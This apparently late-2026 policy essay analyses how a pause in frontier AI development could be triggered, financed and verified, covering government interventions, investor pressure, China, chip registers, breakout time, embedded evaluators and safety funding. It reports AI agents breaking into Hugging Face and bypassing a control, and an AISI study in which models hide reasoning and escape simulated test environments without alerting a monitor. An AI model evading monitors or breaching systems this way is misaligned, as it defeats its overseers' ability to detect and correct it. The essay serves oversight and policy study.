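Amodei's June essay also proposed stronger rules, modelled on aircraft regulation. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release.

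That would constrain developers, but mainly when they release models, and a pause has to limit development. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release. A power to block releases would not have stopped OpenAI from running it.

The US government showed that summer that it could act very quickly against a single company. It took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June and then restricted OpenAI's (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). Nolan describes these interventions as having few rules and little transparency. Neither the developer nor its rivals can plan around them or know whether every company will be treated the same way. The government can already stop companies, at least from releasing models, but it hasn't published what would trigger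 a stop or what would end one.

Only a treaty can bind governments as well as companies. The draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, would bind the United States and China to the same limits on training. A treaty is therefore the strongest device on paper, but no court can force either country to obey it. Each country complies because it expects the other to resume if it cheats, so the same payoff table applies to countries as to companies. A treaty helps by specifying what each country must do, giving inspectors the right to check, and setting penalties for any violations they find.

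### From an option to a proposal

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI worldwide, according to Axios. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, might make humans more likely to lose control. The company therefore wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily stopping AI development so that safety work could catch up, as Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety* reported.

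Having the option to pause doesn't commit anyone to pausing, and neither does Pacing the Frontier, the AI company employees' statement of 28 July. It says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

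Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to support it. Some signatories were more alarmed. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival required a coordinated slowdown.

The signatories cited "intense competitive pressure" and wanted a way to find out whether rivals had slowed down too, so the statement is best read as a request for the missing parts of the payoff table. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that the company had helped shape the wording. That makes the statement more significant than a petition by discontented staff, but it may also explain why the text is so careful.

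On 12 September Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Amodei gave two reasons for the change of mind. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because AI was increasingly building AI. Second, the models that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective, and Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

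The essay sets out three steps, which don't have to happen in strict order:

1. Each developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible.

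Anthropic committed itself to the first step whether or not other developers followed, and asked governments to require it of them. It made sense to promise this alone, because a developer that lets evaluators in loses much less if its rivals don't follow than a developer that stops training. Anthropic therefore had little reason to go back on its promise, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. The commitment problem begins with the second step. Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

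In the essay, Amodei proposes that developers take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have. This isn't a full conditional pause, because he writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The proposal resembles an exit condition for each new model, but the essay's three steps don't specify how much time is adequate or what a developer has to show.

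### How rivals, investors and Washington reacted

By that evening the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with Amodei, according to Parekh. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had come out against a slowdown two days earlier. The agreement was remarkable among such fierce competitors, but it required no sacrifice from them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company can sincerely say it wants everyone to slow down without slowing down itself.

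Investors still took the idea seriously enough to sell shares in Nvidia, which supplies the chips.

Karpf (2026), a critic of the technology industry, agrees that commercial incentives make the risks worse but does not think the companies should be in charge of the remedy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position suits the leader. That is a good reason to have somebody else set the limits, though it doesn't show that the proposal was insincere, since the leader also has the most to lose if rivals cheat.

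President Trump was unsympathetic and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers. On 29 September, though, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

- Developers monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack other systems.
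- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

None of the four layers requires a developer to slow down or stop. The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements, though it acknowledges that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies that signed already had several of the practices in place, and adds that such controls don't always work. The model behind the Hugging Face breach had bypassed one of these controls.

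The signatories read the accord differently. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The outside auditors and board committees could be useful if a later law gave them rules to enforce. Until then, a company that ignored its auditor would lose some goodwill but might face no other penalty.

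In November Amodei called for such a law. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier development more generally. The speed limits are the important addition because they would apply to developing models, not only to releasing them.

In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement in June, since a company can want the world to have an option that it doesn't want to use yet. But rivals can't check whether a company is keeping a promise that depends on its own beliefs.

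On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. A pause would need these measures, but an agreement on them would not itself be a pause. As of early December, no government had adopted a general limit on frontier training that would end when stated safety conditions were met.

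### What investors want from a pause

A developer that has promised its investors rapid growth will find it harder to keep a promise to stop. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published the September essay, and Karpf notes that the company was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Its leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Basu, and also included a warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

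Investors can punish a company for pausing by selling their shares, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and lowers the value of employees' shares. They can also refuse to invest in the next funding round, or press the board to replace the chief executive. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a public purpose alongside profit, so its board has more room than most to accept these consequences, but it can't eliminate them.

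A developer also has to pay for data centres it has already rented. If it stops training but keeps selling access to its existing models, it can use the spare chips to cover some of the rent. A pause that also stops sales is much harder to afford, and investors will expect it to end sooner. A pause should therefore allow any sales that don't add to the danger.

Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". While the company stays private, announcing a pause can't make its share price fall within minutes. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and investors paying that much expect growth.

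Governments face this pressure too. According to Axios, roughly 40 percent of the US stock market is tied to hopes for AI, and a record one third of American wealth is held in those stocks. A president who ordered a long pause would make many voters poorer, at least on paper. This makes governments less likely to start a pause and more eager to declare that its exit condition has been met.

There is also a financial case for credible safety rules. Lenders may wait many years to be fully repaid for a data centre, and a sudden ban after a disaster could ruin the investment. Anthropic experienced a milder disruption of this kind when it went twenty days without its best models. A lender might accept slower growth in exchange for rules that set in advance the conditions for stopping and restarting a training run. This case is stronger for lenders, who want to be repaid, than for shareholders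 hoping to own the company that wins. It is also stronger when the rules apply to every developer, because investors then can't escape them by moving their money to a rival.

Developers could make their promises to pause harder to break by disclosing them to investors. If a company described its trigger and exit condition in its prospectus, investors would buy shares knowing it might pause, and would have less reason to feel cheated if it did. Securities law also punishes companies that mislead investors, so a false account of the policy could be expensive. The company could still change the policy later, but it would have to tell investors.

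### If China keeps going

The most common objection to an American pause is that China would carry on. American developers would lose their lead, and a less cautious or more authoritarian power might build superintelligence first. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued more broadly that if every company in the democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian countries would continue, and he could see no way to persuade them to stop. Chinese open-weight models make the worry more pressing because anyone can download and run them, and no government can recall them once they are released.

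Supporters of a pause reply that it should be mutual. Nolan reports that some experts want something like nuclear arms control, in which each side accepts limits and can verify the other's compliance. In principle this answers the objection, because an agreement that binds both countries doesn't give either one the lead, and both have reason to fear a model that nobody can control. The objection remains strong against a long pause by the United States alone.

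A leading country could pause briefly without losing its lead. If American developers are nine months ahead, a three-month pause uses up at most a third of that lead, and perhaps less if Chinese developers learn partly from American models, since the pause would slow them too. The leader can be careful for roughly as long as its lead lasts, provided that it spends the time on safety and knows how large the lead is. Neither condition is guaranteed, and a government that overestimates its lead could discover the mistake only after losing it.

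A mutual pause would be unequal, because the United States would be pausing in first place and China in second. Amodei wants the United States to pursue coordination with China while keeping its export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. To Washington, this looks like a way to negotiate from strength, but Beijing may see it as an offer to make second place permanent. China would probably want something in return, such as a share in the benefits of safe AI or more access to chips, but more chips would make it easier to cheat on the pause.

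The two governments made a modest start in September when, during a state visit, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would not limit AI development, but governments that have warned each other about real accidents may find it easier to believe that the other side is worried too. That belief raises q in the payoff table, the probability each government assigns to the other's compliance. Unless q rises, even good inspections may not be enough to get an agreement started.

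American lawmakers could also pass a pause that takes effect only when China accepts the same limits and lets outsiders check them. Such a law would address the fear that the United States would stop alone, and it would give China a definite offer to consider. But China could then prevent the pause from ever starting, so the law would still need a smaller set of limits for American developers in the meantime.

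## Checking that development has slowed

Rival developers and governments are unlikely to slow AI development for long unless each can check whether the others are doing the same. Checking requires someone to know what evidence would show a slowdown.

Four things are worth checking: how many chips a party owns, how much computing it is doing, whether any of that computing belongs to a large training run, and whether research is making training more efficient. The number of chips limits what the party could train, and its computing shows what it is training now. More efficient training lets the same chips achieve more, but the research behind it is by far the hardest of the four to see, because a better algorithm may be a few pages of code that a small team tested on a modest number of chips. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects from a small number of factories, and a large training run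 keeps thousands of them busy for months.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists four things inspectors would have to confirm: that a country trained its declared models as it claims, that those models pass whatever tests the rules require, that its known data centres aren't doing undeclared work, and that it has no hidden ones. Strong evidence on three can't make up for weak evidence on the fourth. The scheme covers only work that uses thousands of high-end chips for months, partly because checking smaller projects would mean intruding on ordinary computer users. So even a complete version could miss much of the research into cheaper training.

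### What a funding slump reveals

A slump mainly changes how much new computing power arrives, and outsiders can estimate this reasonably well for the next year or two without inspecting anything. Listed companies publish their capital spending, cash and debts every quarter. Nvidia's sales figures show whether buyers still want chips, and satellite photographs show whether builders are still at work on a site.

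Spending on new chips doesn't show how a developer is using the chips it already has. Suppose a developer has 200,000 chips, and uses 50,000 to train its next model and 150,000 to serve customers. In a slump, it cancels all its orders for new chips, and demand from customers falls by a third, which leaves 50,000 chips idle. Its spending on chips falls to zero, and investors would think it was retreating. But if it moves the idle chips to training, it doubles its training compute in the same quarter.

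Conversely, rising capital spending doesn't prove that a developer has broken its promise to pause training for safety. The developer may keep buying chips because it signed the contracts long ago or wants to serve more customers. Outsiders need to know how a developer divides its compute between training, experiments and customers, but developers rarely publish this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to make public. A privately held developer can publish even less, and a government project might publish nothing.

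Financial accounts are least useful for tracking research, because they don't show how much AI speeds it up. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI's speed-up of its research was large but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

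### Checks that governments could use

Verifying a pause requires better evidence that development has slowed than a slump produces incidentally. The table lists the main methods, with estimates of their readiness drawn mostly from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), Baker and colleagues, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*.

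| Method | What it can establish | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and inspections | Who has which chips, and where | Now, if countries admit inspectors |
| Reports from cloud providers | Who rents large amounts of computing power | Soon, since it needs rules more than new technology |
| Compute accounting | Whether declared work explains nearly everything a data centre did | After more research |
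| Limits built into hardware | That chips stop at a set amount of work, or can't form large clusters | About a year for simple versions, several for tamper-proof ones |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whether staff know of a violation | Now |
| Evaluators inside companies | What a developer is training, and how it makes decisions | Now, where the developer agrees |

Counting chips is the most practical place to start. Scher and Thiergart propose that countries declare their AI data centres and keep a register of who owns the chips inside. Inspectors would visit and look for a random sample of the registered chips, and cameras could watch the buildings between visits. The sample can be small even for a large data centre. If 5 percent of the registered chips are missing, inspectors who look for 60 at random have about a 95 percent chance of noticing. If only 1 percent are missing, they need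 to look for about 300 to have the same chance.

New chips are easier to track than those already in use. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make cutting-edge AI chips, so a register could record each chip as it leaves the factory and then each change of owner. But millions of AI chips were already in use by 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of their locations. Chips could eventually report their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought a secure version of this method was at least two years away.

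A register shows where chips are, but not what they are computing. To show that, a data centre could log its work, and inspectors could re-run samples to check the log. The aim is to account for so much of the chips' time that too little is left for a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues would also compare the log with measurements such as power use. The method isn't ready, partly because inspectors would need a second data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, and rival states would struggle to build one.

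Cloud companies could supply a rougher version much sooner, because they already know how many chips OpenAI and Anthropic rent from them and for how long. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would have providers check the identity and purpose of anyone who rents a large number of chips, much as banks check their customers. A provider might then report that a customer had kept 50,000 chips busy for four months, though not necessarily what the chips were doing. These reports wouldn't cover developers that own their data centres.

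A more ambitious idea is to build the limits into the hardware. A chip could stop after a set number of operations until a regulator renews its licence. In 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* estimated that a simple version, which needs only an update to the chip's built-in software, would take up to a year of research, but rated its resistance to tampering as low. A stronger version, in which engineers seal a small supervising processor in with each chip, needs several years of work. Regulators could also limit the connections between groups of chips, so that each group can answer customers' questions but can't easily join a large training run. Limiting connections is becoming less useful as developers learn to train models over slower ones.

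Hardware limits create their own danger, because whoever can switch off the world's AI chips has a great deal of power. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. That seems necessary, though it would make a quick response harder.

People who know about a secret project are the other main source of evidence. If each has an independent 0.5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 92 percent when 500 people know, but under 10 percent when only 20 know. Whistleblowers are therefore much more likely to expose a secret data centre, which involves many people, than a secret algorithm, which may involve only a few.

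Several weak detection methods can add up. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies each had an independent 10 percent chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 27 percent. That is slightly more than the 25 percent chance of detection that was enough to sustain an agreement between two developers who trusted each other. In practice the methods' failures would overlap, because a group loyal enough to keep quiet may also be good at lying in interviews.

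Most research on verifying a slowdown is about training. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), for example, concentrates on unauthorised development and leaves unauthorised use to later research. That was a sensible priority in 2024, but developers now use their models to do AI research, so a lot of progress could continue during a pause if only training runs are checked.

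Two governments that wanted to begin a pause tomorrow would have to rely mainly on registers, inspectors, cloud records and informants to check compliance. Scher and Thiergart are fairly hopeful about this, because physical access to data centres can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. But governments will be most reluctant to give that kind of access.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party would take to reach a forbidden capability if it abandoned its limits. It needs to be long enough for inspectors to notice a violation and for governments to respond. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed for this by limiting the country's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium so that it would need at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb.

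Some supporters of a pause want to limit AI in the same way. They would ask how long someone with today's permitted models and chips would need to build a dangerous model, as well as whether today's models are dangerous. A proposal from September 2026 would keep every party at least two to three years away from AI that can improve itself without human help or enable biological attacks. The margin is wide because the estimate could easily be wrong. If a three-year estimate turned out to be three times too long, governments would still have a year.

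The basic calculation is short:

time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip).

Suppose the forbidden model takes 10^27 FLOP to train, and each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second. The run takes about 145 days (1.25 × 10^7 seconds) with 200,000 chips and about four years with 20,000. The table shows what happens if better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same model to a third each year, the rate that the MIRI treaty draft cites.

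| When the run starts | Compute needed | With 200,000 chips | With 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^27 FLOP | 145 days | 4 years |
| In 1 year | 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 48 days | 16 months |
| In 2 years | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 16 days | 5 months |

Even the four-year figure is too high. A party with 20,000 chips that started a year from now, using the better algorithms available by then, would finish about 2.3 years from today. Inspectors estimating breakout time therefore have to account for future algorithmic progress.

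The same calculation can set a limit on chips. For this run to take at least a year, no party could have more than about 79,000 chips outside inspectors' view. After one year of algorithmic progress the limit would fall to about 26,000, and after two years to about 8,800. Scher and Thiergart want checks to make a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long as it otherwise would. At this rate of progress, better algorithms would cancel out a hundredfold delay in a little over four years.

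Compute accounting has to become more precise for the same reason. If inspectors can explain 95 percent of what 200,000 chips are doing, the unexplained part equals the work of 10,000 chips. Those chips would need about eight years to complete the run if they started today, but less than 11 months if they started two years from now.

The comparison with uranium also has weaknesses. Physicists know roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a model that can improve itself. A better AI model can also help researchers build the next one, whereas a stock of uranium doesn't help anyone enrich more. Progress may therefore be fastest just before a model becomes dangerous, which is a good reason to stop earlier. The September proposal would even require destroying some of the strongest existing models, and I doubt their owners would agree without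 a very bad incident first.

Somebody would also have to keep the compute limit up to date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests an expert panel that tracks how much compute models need to reach a given score on broad tests of ability, and lowers the limit when a model reaches that score with less. This works for models that developers disclose. To learn about better methods before they appear in a finished model, the panel would need people inside the companies.

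### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies let such people in during the autumn of 2026. In the September essay, Amodei had called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, gave a more specific reason in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The Hugging Face incident arose long before the final version of a model, which was usually all that outsiders got to test.

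On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six people from METR employee-like access. They received company computers and desks, and could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can remove confidential information.

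The first result came three weeks later and is directly relevant to a slowdown. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own work. Brinsa reports that most of the METR staff involved thought AI was probably making Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks about twice as fast. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

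Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason, and it makes research hard to check, since the best evidence that a company has found a better method may be the method itself. METR was at least allowed to disclose that there were redactions and which conclusions depended on them. Outsiders still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR itself said had several plausible interpretations.

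Before the programme began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not do this job. Gyges thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry, because some of its people have strong social ties to AI company employees and it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. This matters most for a pause, because a company that wanted to break its promise could first end the evaluators' access. Everyone would notice, which gives some protection, but a law guaranteeing access would give more.

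OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out what each will do:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far, and plans to test the company's monitoring as well.
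- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

The projects are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that some safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale and is not one of the evaluators, complained that the evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team has to involve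 OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI is right that there are no standards yet. Anthropic had made the same point in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), adding that nobody has settled how to pay for independent evaluators.

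These projects could find serious safety problems, but OpenAI designed them to examine alignment and safeguards, not to measure how much compute it uses for training or how fast its research is going. If OpenAI announced a pause, METR might be able to tell whether the one run it is studying had stopped. Confirming that the company hadn't started another would require wider access.

### Models are becoming harder to monitor

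AI agents do a growing share of the work inside these companies, so checking what a company is doing increasingly means checking what its agents are doing. Evaluators can read the agents' action logs and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell from such evidence what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

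AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

One property is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. AISI gave models mathematics problems without letting them write any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, the Chinese news site ifeng reported, while no model tested earlier had solved problems that would take the student more than about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a given subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of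 thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

The institute also told models to break out of simulated test environments while a monitor could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it made, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The model refused to try in 64 percent of cases, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all cases. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

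This matters more for checking research than for detecting large training runs. The written record may be the only evidence of what a research agent was working on, but inspectors can still look for a large training run by checking chips and power use, which don't depend on what a model writes down. AISI still considers monitoring useful but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

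## Using the time for safety work

Inspectors can confirm that a training run has stopped, but the pause improves safety only if researchers and officials finish useful work before training resumes. That work requires skilled people, computing for experiments, access to current models, and time to write and test rules.

| What safety work needs | In a funding slump | In a planned pause |
|---|---|---|
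| People | Companies and donors may cut jobs, though rivals also poach fewer staff | The developer can move staff over from paused projects |
| Computing | Budgets shrink, but renting chips may get cheaper | Chips meant for training become free |
| Current models | Researchers can still use them unless the owner fails or withdraws them | Researchers can still use them if the pause exempts safety work |
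| Time for rules | Officials have more time but may lose interest | Officials know what they have to finish before work resumes |

Compute is the easiest of these to increase in a pause. In Gan's scenario, moving a tenth of the lab's capability compute to safety research would double the compute for safety. Adding safety researchers is harder. A developer can reassign engineers, as Anthropic did in the summer of 2026, but someone who has spent years making training faster may need months to become good at safety research. In a slump, the problem is keeping the people who already do safety research.

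### Safety staff in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023

Technology companies laid off more than 300,000 people between the start of 2022 and March 2023, according to *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023). Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google reportedly shrank their AI ethics teams, though Google denied it. Twitter eliminated its ethical AI team in November 2022, just after Elon Musk took over. The team had expected this and rushed to release months of research in the weeks before.

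Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. It had about 30 people in 2020, roughly seven after a reorganisation in October 2022, and none by March 2023, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. Microsoft wasn't short of money for AI, since it had invested $11 billion in OpenAI. It was hurrying OpenAI's models into its own products, and the team had been studying the risks of those products. In a recording of a meeting after the October cut, a vice president told the team that the pressure to get the models to customers was "very very high".

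The cuts were smaller than the headlines suggested. Information Age's *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns* put the number of ethics staff affected in the dozens, out of tens of thousands of layoffs. Microsoft had moved most of the team to other jobs in October, and it said that hundreds of its people still worked on these issues (Duffy, 2023, *‘It’s an especially bad time’*). Many of the affected teams worked on problems such as political bias and online abuse rather than on keeping advanced AI under control, so these cuts are only a rough guide to what would happen to alignment researchers.

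But a few dozen layoffs can remove much of a small field. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), based on interviews with AI ethics workers at eight technology companies, describes small, new teams that relied on contractors and volunteers for a significant part of the work. A company can drop contractors quickly, and volunteers have their main jobs to protect. Former employees of Twitch, Amazon's livestreaming site, said it had laid off about 15 percent of the staff who monitored abuse but closed its new AI ethics team altogether (Bloomberg Law, *Twitch Cuts in Safety, AI Ethics Raise Concerns Among Ex-Workers*, 2023).

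Legal duties may protect safety jobs better than good intentions do. Duffy reports that when Mark Zuckerberg announced a second round of layoffs at Meta, he hinted that non-technical staff would suffer most but promised that the company would still meet its "critical and legal obligations". If the law requires a developer to test its models, it is harder for the developer to lay off the people who test them.

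Frontier AI didn't slow down while these companies were cutting staff. This is worse for safety than a real AI slump, because safety teams lose people without gaining extra time.

### How far safety funding depends on AI shares

Many safety researchers work for non-profits. One such non-profit, Redwood Research, helped investigate how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The foundation Coefficient Giving gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025. The foundation's CEO, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that organisations like Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy, and that government safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

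*Anthropic's ownership is like 10% founder*, an essay on safety funding, estimates that donors will give AI safety non-profits about $1.6 billion in 2026, including $1.2 billion from Coefficient. The Coefficient figure looks too high. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Berger expected the foundation to give $2 billion to all causes that year, with about half going to global health charities. Even so, the field depends heavily on Coefficient, which gets most of its money from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

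Much of the next wave of safety funding is held in Anthropic and OpenAI shares. TNW argues that if AI shares fell, the budget for independent checks on AI companies would shrink just as the case for checking them grew stronger.

According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), Anthropic's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and its matching gifts were together worth about $156 billion when the company's shares traded at about $95 on their first day. Four days later, the share price was $87.64 and the total was $144 billion. Only some of this money will go to AI safety, but the $12 billion drop is several times what all donors give to AI safety in a year. The founders' pledges, worth another $112 billion at the initial share price, aren't legally binding.

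The OpenAI Foundation has the same exposure. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion when the company restructured. Taylor points out in *Built to benefit everyone* that the stake grows in value as OpenAI succeeds. It would also lose value if OpenAI failed.

The essay on safety funding calls safety donors "massively overexposed to Anthropic" and advises shareholders to sell most of their stake as soon as they can. But most holders may have to wait up to 180 days after the share sale, and the founders up to a year. If a crash came in early 2027, many would still hold their shares. A donor who already had cash would be in a much better position, because chips would probably be cheaper to rent and good engineers easier to hire.

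During the last big fall in technology shares, in 2022, Coefficient (then called Open Philanthropy) lost almost half of its available assets, but the grants it recommended that year rose from roughly $400 million to more than $650 million (Berger (2023), in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*). It could increase its grants because it had been spending slowly. Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, wrote in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* (2023) that it could roughly double its spending and still have enough for about 20 years.

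Individual projects had more trouble getting funding. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy suspended most new commitments on AI safety, pandemics and related causes for about a month. It then raised its standards so much that only about 55 percent of its recent grants in these areas, by value, would have qualified. One reason was falling share prices. Another was the recent collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose charitable foundation had funded many similar projects that now needed another funder.

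Some FTX grantees had to return money they had received. A non-profit director interviewed in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* said this is unlikely to happen with gifts of Anthropic shares, because the donors earned the shares legitimately. Safety groups can therefore protect themselves by asking for several years of funding in advance while share prices are high.

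### Research budgets in earlier downturns

Businesses tend to cut research when the economy shrinks. The Chicago Fed, a branch of the US central bank, found that at least one measure of research and development (R&D) fell in every US recession year it examined, except those in the early 1980s.

The average hides a difference between companies that can borrow easily and those that can't. *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (Aghion, Askenazy and colleagues, 2012) found that companies without credit problems invest more in R&D during downturns. Companies with tight credit cut it sharply in recessions and don't raise it by as much in recoveries. This pattern appeared only in industries that rely heavily on outside finance or own few physical assets.

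OpenAI and Anthropic fit that description better than Google does because they depend more on outside capital and rent most of their computing. If they followed the pattern, their safety work might stay below its old level after investors returned. But these studies cover all research, and a developer could choose to protect its safety team while making cuts elsewhere.

### Calculating the safety gain

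Suppose safety researchers normally do one unit of work a month, and a given capability would arrive in month 12 without a slowdown. They would have done 12 units by then. The safety gain from a slowdown is any additional work it lets them do before the capability arrives.

In a year-long slump, safety work falls to 0.6 units a month, so researchers do 7.2 units that year. If the capability arrives in month 21, they work nine more months at the normal rate and finish 16.2 units, 4.2 more than without the slump. But if developers catch up quickly and it arrives in month 13, researchers finish only 8.2 units, 3.8 fewer than without the slump. The same loss would result if the slump cut safety budgets but hardly affected training.

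Suppose instead that developers pause for nine months and double their safety work during the pause. Researchers do 18 units during the pause and 12 afterwards, for a total of 30 by month 21, a gain of 18. Half of this gain comes from the delay and half from doubling the work.

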